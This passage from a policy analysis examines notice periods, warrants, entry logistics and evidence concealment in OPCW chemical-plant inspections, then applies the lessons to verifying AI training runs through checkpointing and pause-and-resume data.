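- it will not exceed the treaty's maximum length, unless the company agrees.

Officials can draft most of this statement from the notification and the company's declaration. If a company receives both notices at hour 6 and does not reply, BIS can go to a judge at hour 10, which leaves 38 hours before the inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site and 110 before they reach an OCPF. The law does not define "promptly", so a notification on a Friday evening might still delay the inspection of a Schedule 2 site.

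Refusal therefore seems a poor way to avoid an inspection, but a cautious company lawyer might still prefer a warrant to consent. A warrant lists the areas and documents in advance, whereas consent covers any area, item or record that the inspectors need for their task.

It is illegal to willfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection, or to delay or disrupt one. The statute does not specify how this fits with the right to withhold consent. The most natural reading is that the company may refuse until a judge has issued the warrant and must then allow entry. The President can also refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. According to UKNA, by contrast, member states cannot refuse an OPCW inspection.

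The legal standard is higher for challenge inspections. If the company refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, or evidence giving reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The state requesting the inspection may have intelligence that it will not share with an American court, or suspicions too weak to meet that standard. The inspectors could then land 12 hours after the notification and still have no right to enter the plant.

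### Whether American law would allow an inspection without notice

American law requires written notice before every inspection, but it sets no minimum time between the notice and the inspectors' arrival. The six-hour rule in the U.S. Code limits how long the government may take to pass on a notification from the OPCW. If the treaty required no advance notice, an official could hand the plant manager the written notice at the gate, and the inspection could begin that morning if the manager consented.

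Under the present treaty, the six-hour rule prevents surprise in routine inspections because the OPCW has to notify the government before the team lands. The exception for notice given "as soon as possible thereafter" would apply if officials could not reach the owner, but probably not if they deliberately withheld notice. For challenge inspections, the statute lets the State Department notify the company "at any appropriate time", so the department could lawfully wait until the inspectors were at the gate.

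An unwilling company would still gain some time, because under the statute the government applies for a warrant after giving notice. The operator would know about the inspection while the judge considered the application. The four-hour period for consent would add to the delay, but BIS set that period by regulation, so the department could shorten it without a new law. If Congress copied this statute for an agreement on AI data centers, unannounced inspections would work only at companies that agreed to them. To surprise the others, officials would need the power to obtain a warrant before giving notice.

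## Receiving the inspectors at the point of entry and taking them to the site

While the plant prepares, the escort team gets ready to meet the inspectors at the airport. The team has 12 hours from the inspectors' landing to check their documents and equipment and bring them to the plant. The state can meet that deadline only if it made several arrangements with the Secretariat long before the notification arrived.

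### What a state must settle in advance

Under Part II of the verification annex, a state must name its points of entry within 30 days of the Convention entering into force for it. Inspectors must be able to reach any inspection site within 12 hours from at least one of them. Because a challenge inspection can take place anywhere, the points of entry in effect have to cover the whole country, including regions with no declared plants. If the Secretariat thinks a state has named too few, or that a proposed change would slow inspections down, it consults the state but cannot choose a point of entry itself. Any change takes effect only after 30 days.

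The state also approves the inspectors individually. The Secretariat sends it a list of names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications. The state can reject anyone on the list in writing within 30 days, without giving a reason, and anyone it does not reject counts as accepted. If it rejects so many people that the Secretariat cannot staff its inspections, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council. The state must issue the inspectors' visas, valid for at least two years, within the same 30 days.

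Each state also gives the Secretariat a standing diplomatic clearance number for chartered aircraft. The Secretariat puts the number in the flight plan and notes there that the plane is an inspection aircraft. After landing, the state provides parking, guards, servicing and fuel. The OPCW pays for all of these except parking, and the state may not charge landing fees.

Many states have not made all these arrangements. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) gives the position on 31 May 2025:

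| Arrangement | States that had made it | States that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Visas | 144 had issued or promised two-year visas, or required none | 29 issued visas for a year or less; 20 had given no usable answer |
| Points of entry | 142 | 51 |
| Clearance numbers for chartered aircraft | 51 permanently and 15 year by year; 28 more had explained how to get one quickly | 99 |
| Radio frequencies for the inspectors | 86 | 107 |

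The OPCW warns that these gaps could seriously delay its response to a request for a challenge inspection. They probably matter less for industry inspections, which took place in only 39 countries in 2025. Most states without a point of entry probably have no plant large enough to inspect, and a team going to an ordinary plant can usually take a scheduled flight.

Visas could cause trouble even for routine inspections. If a visa lasts a year or less, the Secretariat has to apply for new ones often, and an application shortly before a trip could alert the government that inspectors are coming. The government would not learn which site they plan to visit, but it might get this warning well before the official notification. The Secretariat could guard against this by renewing many inspectors' visas at once, whether or not it plans to send them. For challenge inspections, it suggests that states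 waive the visa requirement for inspectors who travel on a laissez-passer, the United Nations' travel document.

### Six airports or one

UKNA lists six points of entry: Belfast International, Durham Tees Valley, Edinburgh, Manchester, Southampton and London Stansted. Inspectors usually land at the one closest to the plant. India has about 13 times the area of the United Kingdom but only one point of entry. According to the manual by India's National Authority CWC, every team arrives and leaves through Delhi.

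The British arrangement keeps journeys short, since few plants in Britain can be more than a few hours' drive from one of the six airports. But each airport handles fewer than two inspections a year on average, so the border officers on duty may never have met an OPCW team. Officials in Delhi get much more practice, because one airport handles all of India's inspections. India can probably get a team through the formalities faster, because it has a single set of contacts and a room the escorts already know.

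The team then loses time on the journey. The flight from Delhi to Chennai, on the south-east coast, takes almost three hours, and the team also has to wait for a connection and drive to the plant. This fits into 12 hours if the team lands in Delhi in the morning. If it lands late in the evening, it might have to wait for the first flight the next day and would reach the plant with little time to spare. The Secretariat therefore has to allow for most of the 12 hours when it books flights for a remote Indian plant, but could often allow much less for a British one.

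### The reception, step by step

British escorts meet the inspectors on arrival. The inspectors hand over their mandate, and the lead escort opens it and checks its accuracy and the Director-General's signature. The mandate names the country, the site, the point of entry and the inspectors. It also states the type and aims of the inspection, gives any special instructions, and refers to a list of the equipment the inspectors may use. The escorts and a border officer then compare the inspectors' United Nations passports with the notification and the mandate.

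Next, the escorts' technical adviser goes through the equipment with one of the inspectors. It comes in sealed holdalls, so they have to break the seals, and they may put on new ones before the drive to the site. In India, the escorts first check that the seals are intact and then compare the serial numbers with those the Secretariat has provided.

The two sides then discuss the days ahead. British escorts pass on anything the plant has raised, such as its safety rules, which staff are available, what it is making and where it keeps its records. They also explain the hotel and travel arrangements. They then set off with the inspectors and tell the plant when to expect them. Indian escorts follow nearly the same order, except that they confirm the inspectors' identities before they accept the mandate.

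At most of these steps the escort has something to check but little that it can refuse.

| Step | What the escort may refuse | What the escort may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the team | Inspection work by anyone who is not a designated inspector | Delay the team's entry, or charge customs duty on its equipment |
| Passports | Someone whom the notification does not name | Have a named inspector removed from the team |
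| Mandate | Nothing, although it can query a mistake | Narrow the aims or substitute another site |
| Seals, serial numbers and documents | An item that lacks the Secretariat's documents and marks, or does not fit its description | Damage an item, alter its data, or check it without an inspector present |
| Setting items aside | Use of the excluded item during the inspection | Hold the item without a joint seal or other joint control |
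| Logistics talk | Nothing | Let the talk push the arrival past the 12-hour limit |
| Resealing and departure | Nothing | Hold the team back to give the plant more time |

The general rules do not cover mistakes in the mandate. If the mandate named a different site from the notification, the escort would have good reason to object, because the state would have had no notice for that site. The inspectors may contact The Hague at any time while they are in the country, so a phone call could settle a clerical error.

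The escort also has no right to read the inspectors' papers, which have the same protection as a diplomat's. Before they leave The Hague, inspectors study the plant's earlier declarations and inspection reports and draft a preliminary inspection plan. They can bring this draft through the airport without showing it to anyone. The plant therefore does not know which buildings the inspectors want to see first, even though it has days to prepare.

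### What the escort may do with the equipment

The escort has more discretion during the equipment check than at any other step. Inspectors' equipment also has diplomatic protection, so member states had to agree on how an official could examine it. Their rules are in the OPCW's *Procedures for the Inspection of Equipment* (1997).

The escort may examine every item of equipment, including its software, to confirm that the Secretariat has approved it and that it suits this type of inspection. It may read the certificates, look the item over and run any test that does no damage, including those the Secretariat uses for calibration and approval. Inspectors must be present throughout and may not cause unnecessary delay. A team leader who thinks a test could disable an instrument must tell the escort, which must take the team leader's suggestions into account.

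For an ordinary inspection, inspectors bring little that needs a long examination. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office lists a GPS receiver, a camera, a tape measure, a secure telephone, a computer, USB sticks, a printer, seals, an air monitor and protective clothing. Its officials usually check these items at the airport.

Every item must belong to a type that the member states have approved. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) has 93 entries, of which 41 are for health and safety. Approval can be slow even for trivial items. In 1999 the Secretariat asked for permission to use duct tape, which inspectors need to tape up their protective suits, and the member states did not approve it until 2010. Approval for sun hats and miner's lamps took as long.

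When the Secretariat buys a new model of equipment, it lets states examine it before first using it. The OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026), issued on 16 April, covers a magnifying glass, a travel bag, a head torch and Apple AirTags, and sets their first use for 30 days later. If the Secretariat denies a state access to a new item, the state may ban that item from its territory. A state that ignored the invitation would probably have no such right, so it could not object when the team landed that an item was unfamiliar.

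Analytical instruments are likely to take longer to check. Under the 2010 list, an instrument for chemical analysis must be able to suppress data on chemicals unrelated to the inspection and to report only whether scheduled chemicals are present. The escort must be able to verify these functions at the point of entry. The functions protect the plant's trade secrets, but verifying them probably requires a demonstration, whereas checking a camera only requires reading its serial number. Since British officials have such equipment sent straight to the plant, some of the checking may happen there.

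A state can also restrict how inspectors use an approved item, to protect confidential information or for safety. For example, it might not allow a particular device in an area with flammable vapour. If the restriction is for safety, the two sides should agree on another method that still meets the aims of the inspection. These restrictions apply at the plant, so they do not justify leaving the item at the airport. Under the rules for challenge inspections, the state can limit equipment further.

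If the escort excludes an item, the two sides put it under joint seal or joint control at the airport, and the inspection goes ahead without it. The inspectors may ask to use similar equipment owned by the plant, and the state must help as far as it can. The inspectors record the exclusion and the escort's reasons in their report, along with any discussion of how to carry out the check.

The escort may check the equipment again when the team leaves the country, and it returns anything it excluded on arrival. By then the state's main concern is what the inspectors might be taking with them. If an instrument has detachable parts that could retain chemicals or data from the site, it must be possible to remove them. If the state has shown that someone modified an item or used it for the wrong purpose, and the escort cannot resolve the matter with the team leader, the inspectors may go home, but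 the item stays behind under joint seal until a representative of the Secretariat can help settle the dispute.

### Twelve hours to reach the site

The treaty words some of the state's duties more strictly than others. The state must "ensure" the team's immediate entry, and do "everything in its power" to get the inspectors, their equipment and their supplies safely to the site and later to the point of exit. It must also "as necessary, assist" the team in reaching the site within 12 hours of its arrival. A state would have a reasonable defence if it offered a car and a snowstorm held it up, but not if it kept the inspectors at passport control.

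The 12 hours begin when the team arrives at the point of entry, so the equipment check, the logistics talk and any night in a hotel all count towards them. The 1997 procedures require the state to finish checking the equipment in time for both sides to meet the treaty's other deadlines. The reception can therefore last two hours at most if the plant is ten hours away, but in principle up to ten hours if the plant is two hours away.

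National authorities do not seem to publish figures for how long the reception takes. Judging by the tasks involved, an hour or two should be enough for two to four inspectors with ordinary equipment, and several hours if they bring analytical instruments. This is only an estimate, and the time probably varies with the airport and the escorts' experience.

A slow reception will not always delay the inspection. If the plant expects the inspectors at 9 a.m., they could land at 9 p.m. the day before and stay in a hotel. If the equipment check then took three hours instead of one, the inspectors would sleep less but could still reach the gate on time.

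A late flight can give the plant more time without anyone breaking the rules. The notice periods are minimums, the notification gives only an estimated time of arrival, and the 12 hours start when the team lands. If an airline cancels a flight and the inspectors arrive a day later, the plant has another day to prepare. Lost luggage could also slow a team down or leave it short of equipment. The AirTags, which the OPCW classes as tracking equipment, may help inspectors find a missing bag.

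Challenge inspections have a longer limit for the journey. According to an OPCW fact sheet in the Indian manual, the state has up to 36 hours after the team lands to bring it to the site, and agreement on the perimeter can take up to 72 hours after landing. With the 12 hours of notice before landing, inspectors might not reach the site until 48 hours after the notification, which is the same amount of time a Schedule 2 plant is guaranteed. The team arrives in the country much sooner for a challenge inspection than for a routine one, but the operator does not necessarily get less warning. Some time limits differ if the state has already declared the site.

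### Refused visas and closed borders

In October 2021, Syria refused a visa to one member of an OPCW team due in Damascus later that month, according to the news agency AFP's *Syria must admit chemical weapons inspectors* (2021). At the OPCW, Western governments called on Syria to let the inspectors in. Syria continued to refuse, and the OPCW declined to send the team, according to the news site MENA Affairs' *Assad regime repeatedly denies visa to OPCW weapons inspector*. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, instead invited the Syrian foreign minister to meet him in person.

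The dispute was about Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, which the OPCW did not consider accurate or complete, and did not involve commercial plants. But any state could use the same method against an industry inspection. Under the treaty, a government's objection to an inspector takes effect after 30 days, whereas refusing a visa keeps the inspector out immediately. The Secretariat must then either send the rest of the team, which lets the state decide who inspects it, or send nobody, which lets the state avoid the inspection for the time being.

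The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted far more inspections than any visa dispute. By 1 October 2021, the Secretariat had carried out only 38 industry inspections that year, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Impact of the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2021). Despite long consultations with the states concerned, it could not establish a basis for going ahead with most of the planned inspections. It gave priority to Schedule 1 facilities and to first inspections at Schedule 2 and 3 sites, and accepted that it would not complete the year's programme. Inspectors continued to work at chemical weapons storage and destruction facilities under temporarily modified rules.

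There were 80 inspections in 2021, more than half of them in the last three months, so restrictions must have eased towards the end of the year. In its report on the year, the OPCW (2022) counted industry verification among the areas where it had continued to make progress despite the restrictions. That is a generous description, since 80 inspections was only a third of the yearly number before the pandemic.

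The episode shows that immediate entry depends on a country's border rules, whatever the treaty requires, although the OPCW does not accuse any state in its update of breaking its duty to admit inspectors. It probably also made inspections less of a surprise. If the Secretariat had to discuss the terms of a visit with a government beforehand, that government could expect the inspection well before the formal notification. A state with something to hide might find health restrictions more useful than refusing a visa, because they would apply to all travellers and would not look like an attempt to block the OPCW.

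Much less public evidence exists about rejected equipment. Inspectors record rejections in their reports, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often escorts exclude an item or whether their reasons were good. The same is true of slow journeys from the airport.

### How much time a state could gain

A state that wanted to give a plant more time could try to use the full 12 hours. The time gained would depend on how long the Secretariat expected the reception and the journey to take. Suppose it allows four hours for a Schedule 2 plant, so the inspectors land 44 hours after the notification. If the escort takes 12 hours to bring them to the gate, they arrive at hour 56, and the plant gains eight hours on top of its 48. An OCPF would gain the same eight hours on top of its 120. If the Secretariat allowed the full 12 hours, the state could not gain the plant any extra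 time without missing the deadline.

Such delays would be easy to disguise. The escort could test every instrument, raise questions about serial numbers or book a late connecting flight, any of which could pass for ordinary caution or bad luck. But the team leader can call headquarters in The Hague, and the final report on every inspection has to cover how well the state cooperated, so repeated delays would leave a record. The benefit would also be small, because a plant that has already had two days' notice, let alone five, would rarely need another eight hours.

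Excluding an instrument might help a dishonest state more than delaying the inspectors would. A team that came to take samples but lost the use of its own mass spectrometer might have to rely on the plant's equipment. However, the grounds for exclusion are narrow. A false claim would also be risky, because the instrument and its documents stay at the airport under joint control, and the Secretariat could later show that nothing was wrong with the instrument.

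A state can gain the most time by refusing entry, since the Secretariat cannot force its way into a country. But the state cannot conceal a refusal from the OPCW, and other governments are likely to take it as a sign that the state has something to hide. A state that wants to appear compliant can therefore realistically gain only a few hours at the airport.

Those hours matter little after a long notice period, but they would matter a great deal without one. If the Secretariat notified the state only when the team landed, the escorts would learn the name of the site at the airport and could telephone the plant from there. The operator would still have up to 12 hours before the inspectors reached the gate. To surprise the operator, the Secretariat would need to keep the name of the site from the escorts until they were close to it, or station inspectors nearby.

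## What a chemical plant could change before the inspectors arrive

A few more hours at the airport matter only if the plant can use them to get rid of evidence. The Convention's notice periods rest on the assumption that most signs of a breach would still be there after 48 or 120 hours, but only some evidence lasts that long. The table gives rough estimates for an operator who has broken the rules and starts hiding the breach as soon as the notification arrives. They are drawn mainly from American government studies of 1993 and 1994.

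| Evidence | Could the operator remove or alter it in 48 hours? | In 120 hours? | What inspectors could still find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production in progress | Yes | Yes | An idle line, or one making a lawful product |
| Stocks | Yes, if they are small | Probably, unless they are very large | Less of the chemical than the records imply |
| Chemical traces | Unlikely | Unlikely | Traces in the equipment, the building and the waste |
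| Equipment and piping in a single-purpose plant | No | No | The equipment itself |
| Equipment and piping in a plant built for fast changes | Perhaps | Probably | A plant too elaborate for its declared products |
| Records | Single documents, but hardly three consistent years | Possibly one consistent year | Documents that contradict each other |

### Production, stocks and traces

Production in progress is the easiest evidence to hide, because the operator only has to stop the line. An idle line would not by itself look suspicious, so inspectors would have to rely on traces the production left behind.

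Stocks take more effort, but a truck can carry away a small quantity in an afternoon. Someone may notice, especially if the site is already being watched. In August 1990, an American satellite photographed specialised trucks collecting barrels at Rabta, a Libyan factory that the United States had accused of making chemical weapons and had been watching for years. At an ordinary commercial plant, where trucks come and go every day, a missing stock is more likely to show up in the accounts than to be seen leaving.

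Chemical traces last much longer. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, explained in its December 1993 study *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation* that chemicals soak into rubber seals and concrete floors and stay there after the operator flushes the pipes. In one trial inspection, a team wiped equipment, sampled waste, and tested the air in warehouses and on packaging lines, and found traces of a pesticide two months after production had ended. Other chemicals may disappear sooner than the one pesticide in this single trial, but two months is about 12 times the longest notice period.

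To find traces, the inspectors still have to take samples in the right places. Laboratory instruments can detect a few parts per trillion of a known chemical, but the agency warned that they might do worse in a multi-purpose plant, where other compounds interfere. According to UKNA, the OPCW takes samples only occasionally, and mostly at Schedule 2 sites. So traces probably remain after the notice period at almost every plant, but inspectors at most OCPFs don't test for them.

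### How fast a plant can change its equipment

In February 1989 the director of the CIA, William Webster, told a Senate committee that Libya could make its plant at Rabta look like a pharmaceutical factory in "fewer than 24 hours". This was reportedly one reason the United States turned down an offer by the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to allow a single inspection. If other chemical plants could be disguised as quickly, even 48 hours' notice would be far too long.

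Other experts thought changing a plant took much longer. The German company Bayer spent two years rebuilding a single-purpose plant so that it could make two related chemicals, and each later switch between them took three to four weeks. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that converting a single-purpose pesticide plant to weapons production would take at least several weeks. It doubted that anyone could clean such a plant well enough afterwards to deceive on-site inspectors.

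These estimates do not really contradict Webster's, because he was talking about how the plant looked, and appearances could be faked. According to press reports, Libya staged a fire at Rabta in March 1990 with painted scorch marks, burning tyres and rushing ambulances, and American intelligence took several days to realise it was fake. Damage is easy to fake in satellite images, but an inspector inside the buildings would have seen that they were undamaged.

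Weapons producers can use standard vessels, pumps and columns, so no single item reveals a plant's purpose, and an operator may have nothing to remove. Inspectors on site have to judge whether the whole design makes engineering and economic sense for the declared product. An operator can hardly redesign a plant in five days, so this evidence should still be there when they arrive. But recognising it takes an experienced chemical engineer, and the operator can dispute the engineer's judgement.

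Multi-purpose plants are the exception. The agency thought that a plant designed for rapid conversion might switch in a few days with little chance of detection. But it would be expensive, at about $150 million at the time, and would take about four years to design and build in most developing countries. A plant also designed for rapid decontamination would probably lose money, which would look suspicious.

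These figures may be unreliable, because much of the analysis of conversion came from research in the late 1960s and early 1970s and was already old in 1993. The agency also observed that the chemical industry was building more multi-purpose plants to keep up with changes in technology. An unusually flexible plant stands out less as ordinary plants become more flexible.

### Why a material balance is harder to falsify

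The material balance at a Schedule 2 site is a sum that has to come out right for each chemical:

opening stock + production + purchases = consumption + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

Imports count as purchases and exports as sales. Suppose a plant starts the year with 20 tonnes, makes 300, consumes 180, sells 110 and loses 5. It should have 25 tonnes left. If the inspectors find only 10, the operator has to explain the missing 15, and every explanation has to agree with other documents. Another 15 tonnes of sales would need a customer, invoices and delivery notes. If the operator blamed losses, they would rise from 5 tonnes to 20, which would look strange beside the waste records and the figures for other years. Lower production would have to match the batch logs and raw material purchases. Each year's closing stock is also the next year's opening stock, so changing one year's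 figures affects later years.

Inspectors check the bookkeeping as well as the totals. According to the OPCW's advice to Schedule 2 sites, they compare batch records, daily inventories and figures on the plant's screens to test whether the recording system is sound. They also ask how the plant collects its data, and they use waste analyses to check that nobody has diverted the chemical. Suppliers, hauliers and customers hold matching records for some of these documents, and the operator cannot alter those.

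The check at an OCPF is lighter because inspectors verify a range. If a site has declared production of between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, an operator that made 4,500 tonnes could leave out 500 without affecting the result. The OPCW lists production records and batch sheets for these inspections but no purchase or sales records, and inspectors ask for waste analyses only if something needs clarifying. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office says inspectors may look at a selection of months and extrapolate. This gives some protection, because the operator does not know which months they will choose. But an operator who altered the records would have fewer documents to make consistent, and inspectors would have little outside the production records to check them against.

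The OCPF also has more time to alter its records. Excluding the current year, a Schedule 2 site has 48 hours to alter 36 months of records, or 80 minutes per month, while an OCPF has 120 hours to alter 12 months, or ten hours per month. Schedule 3 sites also have 120 hours for one year's records, so how hard those records are to falsify depends on whether the inspectors draw up a balance, as the British guide expects, or only check production.

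### Fraud that starts before the notification

An operator who plans a breach can keep false records from the first day, in which case the length of the notice doesn't affect the records.

Mengel, Dee and colleagues (1994) considered this kind of planned violation in *Chemical Weapons Convention Verifiability Assessment*. They served as an independent panel for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and judged whether the treaty's rules would deter or reveal each of a series of possible violations, assuming skilled inspectors and access to satellite photographs. They relied on expert judgement and ran no trials at real plants.

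The panel thought that routine inspections could verify declarations "to a high degree" but were not designed to catch a determined cheat. It saw no practical way to detect a declared plant that made more of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical than it reported. Inspectors expect to find the chemical there, so neither taking samples nor examining the equipment would prove overproduction. The panel wanted inspectors to have methods for tracing chemicals from raw materials to finished product. The material balance partly does this, but it only tests what is in the books, so it may still add up if the operator has left out both the extra product and its raw materials.

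The panel was more confident about former weapons factories and sites where states destroy their stockpiles. There the treaty provides for surveillance between visits or for inspectors who stay on the site, so nobody has to rely on evidence surviving until the next inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment also considered installing monitors in commercial plants in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study of the treaty's effects on American industry. It concluded that monitors might be open to tampering but could make inspections less intrusive if the two were used together. The study, which had reviewers from chemical companies, universities and government, counted advance notice among the protections for trade secrets.

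### Trial inspections and Iraq

Besides the Canadian, Dutch and Australian trials during the negotiations, lists by the Conference on Disarmament include a national trial by Yugoslavia and a second one by West Germany, which practised a challenge inspection. New Zealand reported on a trial in February 1991, and another Conference paper covered two joint practice challenge inspections. The pesticide traces are more informative about notice than the number of trials.

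UKNA reports that Britain and some other states have since practised challenge inspections with the OPCW to make sure they are ready to receive one. These exercises can show whether officials are able to get a team to a site on time, but they reveal little about concealment unless someone at the site is seriously trying to hide something.

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq tried seriously to hide its banned weapons from UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched the country for them. UNSCOM's inspectors arrived without notice and could photograph, take samples and read documents without restriction. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) gives two opposite readings of what happened. The committee had held a hearing, put more than 130 questions to the government, and used a classified intelligence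 estimate.

Karen Jansen, an American officer who had led one of the UN teams, wrote that surprise had helped but access to the sites mattered more. Although Iraq had had months to clean up the obvious sites, trained inspectors could still tell which explanations did not hold up. They found parts of a nuclear programme, undeclared missile warheads, and machinery for making chemical bomb casings in a sugar factory in Mosul.

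The intelligence agencies drew a pessimistic conclusion from the inspections in Iraq. They reasoned that if inspectors with such wide powers could miss things a government was determined to hide, the OPCW would miss more. Iraq had revealed a good deal about its chemical programme under inspection, but the agencies did not expect further visits to establish exactly how many weapons and how much agent it had made or stored.

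Both can be right, since Jansen was asking whether inspectors would notice that something was wrong and the agencies were asking whether they could account for everything. Inspectors still found machinery and weak explanations after Iraq had months to prepare, so they would probably find them after five days' notice. Quantities were harder to establish even when inspectors arrived unannounced. But Iraq is a poor test of how notice affects inspections, because inspectors gave none before a visit and Iraq knew for years that they were coming. Nobody ran comparable inspections with 48 or 120 hours' warning.

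The Senate committee largely accepted the agencies' doubts about detecting a sophisticated violation, especially a small one. It also thought inspections could sometimes raise well-founded questions, which governments would then have to pursue.

### The flexible plant with five days' notice

A multi-purpose plant that makes only unlisted chemicals is the hardest case for the Convention's notice rules. It gets 120 hours' notice and may be able to change its equipment within days. The inspection lasts 24 hours, the records check is light, and sampling is rare. Inspectors may suspect that a very flexible plant makes no commercial sense, but this is hard to follow up because they generally have no right to see financial data. An operator could stop unlawful production when told of the inspection, show the inspectors a lawful process, and resume after they leave.

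Inspections are part of the reason a government would avoid cheating at a declared plant, so these plants would become more attractive to a cheat if long notice made inspections easy to defeat. This weakens the argument that long notice does little harm because the cheating would happen elsewhere. Support for that argument comes from American intelligence analysts, who thought violations were unlikely at declared sites, and from the Office of Technology Assessment, which judged it simpler to build a secret factory than to convert a single-purpose plant.

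Challenge inspections allow less time to prepare. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the state must bring the team to a declared facility within 24 hours of landing. With 12 hours' notice before the landing, the plant could have as little as 36 hours, compared with 120 for a routine inspection. The team would also be larger and could stay for up to 84 hours. But the Office of Technology Assessment expected governments not to "waste" a challenge on a site already open to routine inspection, unless routine visits had left persistent suspicions. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, which fits this prediction. A flexible plant will probably only ever receive routine inspections, with five days' notice.

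Sampling is a better answer, because it relies on evidence that lasts and needs no change to the notice period. It would cost more, because it needs a larger team and laboratory space. A state could also dispute the result by attributing an undeclared chemical to earlier production or to a clerical error in its declaration, as Mengel and colleagues pointed out. Or it could restrict sampling on grounds of confidentiality. Even so, more frequent sampling at multi-purpose OCPFs would probably do more to close this gap than shortening the notice by a day or two.

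The last reply is that inspections may still deter violations. A state that wants usable weapons must make a chemical, store it, fill munitions and stockpile them, and the panel argued that every step adds a risk of exposure. The Senate committee thought that a few well-publicised discoveries could discourage other governments even if most violations went unnoticed.

Routine inspections add only a little to the risk of exposure at an OCPF. About 3% of these sites received one in 2024. If every site had the same chance each year, the chance of at least one inspection in ten years would be about 26%. The chance is higher for plants that score high in the selection, as many flexible plants do. If five days' notice let a guilty operator pass half of the inspections, the yearly risk of exposure would fall from 3% to 1.5%. Whether that risk would deter a government depends largely on how it expects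 other states to respond if inspectors find something.

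## How fast an AI training run can be paused, and what a pause costs

Even a flexible chemical plant may need days to switch to a lawful product, but an AI data center can stop a training run within minutes and resume it later from a checkpoint. If an agreement limited training runs, an operator violating it could save the run, give the chips other work until the inspectors left, and then resume training. The cost of the pause would depend mainly on how long the inspectors stayed.

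### What a checkpoint contains

A training run consists of thousands of short steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), combine their results and update the parameters. Each step starts from the state the previous one left, so a developer can resume a run from the end of any step. That state consists of the parameters, the optimizer's record of earlier adjustments, and the position in the training data.

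The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters. A full checkpoint from the main phase of training takes up 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per parameter. Reflection saved one every 250 steps. Its software copies the training state into the host machines' memory while training continues, and a separate program writes it to storage. That program can finish writing the checkpoint even if the training run crashes.

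*FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, gives 30 minutes as the typical interval between checkpoints. The cluster operator Lablup found longer intervals in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), its study of a cluster with 504 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use for training. The median interval was 1.4 to 3.3 hours, depending on the phase of training, and saving each checkpoint took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds.

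The interval between checkpoints matters when a run fails, because the developer loses all work since the last checkpoint. A standard formula gives the best interval as √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. With 18-second saves and 56.2 hours between failures, the best interval is about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the cluster used in its main phase. Each failure there set training back by 0.98 hours on average. A planned pause avoids this loss, because the operator can save just before stopping.

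### Why large runs are built to survive interruptions

The chips in a large run usually work in lockstep, so a single broken chip can stop them all. This happens more often in runs that use more chips. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, including 47 planned for maintenance or changes to the run. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant intervention by staff.

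Later training runs were also interrupted often. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days and had to recover the run 103 times. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained one model on 9,600 GPUs for three months. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 175 incidents in that run, including 20 deliberate restarts to change code or data. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reports hardware interruptions several times an hour. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) assumes a failure every 18 minutes for a run on about 100,000 GPUs.

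Developers measure their success by the share of time spent on useful training, often called goodput. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) explains that a system that spends 10% of its time recovering from failures has a goodput of 90%. It reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5.

| Run | Chips | Average time between interruptions | Share of time in useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
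| Cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* | 480 in use | 56 hours | not given |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | about 12 hours | up to 97% |
| Beam, main phase | 6,144 | about 4.7 hours | 77%, rising to 92% in the last 3.4 days |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | well under an hour | 93% |
| Assumed case in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% with ordinary recovery, 80% with the new method |

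The companies count interruptions and useful time slightly differently, so small differences in the table mean little. The figure for Beam also includes 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for something else. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 98.48% availability for a run on tens of thousands of chips that finished within 30 days.

The last row of the table shows why developers invest so much in recovery. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and ordinary recovery stops all the chips for 10 of them, only 8 minutes of training remain. The new method divides the chips into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. After a failure, all 12 groups stop for 3 minutes, then 11 resume training while the twelfth takes another 7 minutes to recover. Useful training time is therefore (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80% of the total.

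Developers also stop runs on purpose. Deliberate restarts made up 17.3% of the incidents on ByteDance's training platform over three months. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes another system for handling interruptions, distinguishes planned interruptions, such as scheduled maintenance, from sudden failures. An inspection with 48 hours' notice would be a planned interruption, and the staff and software already have a routine for those.

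Cloud companies sell spare computing capacity at a discount and can take it back on about two minutes' notice, according to *LiveR* (2026). In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a cluster where the scheduler may interrupt any task at any time to make room for a more urgent one.

### How long stopping and restarting take

Restarting takes longer than stopping. The software has to assign machines, reconnect the chips to one another, and load the checkpoint and the training data. For Beam, the median time from an interruption to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. The chips then needed another 50 minutes to return to 95% of their normal speed, so a typical restart took about an hour.

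ByteDance has a faster method for changing code, which leaves the machines and most of their software in place. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, training resumed within 65 seconds of the request.

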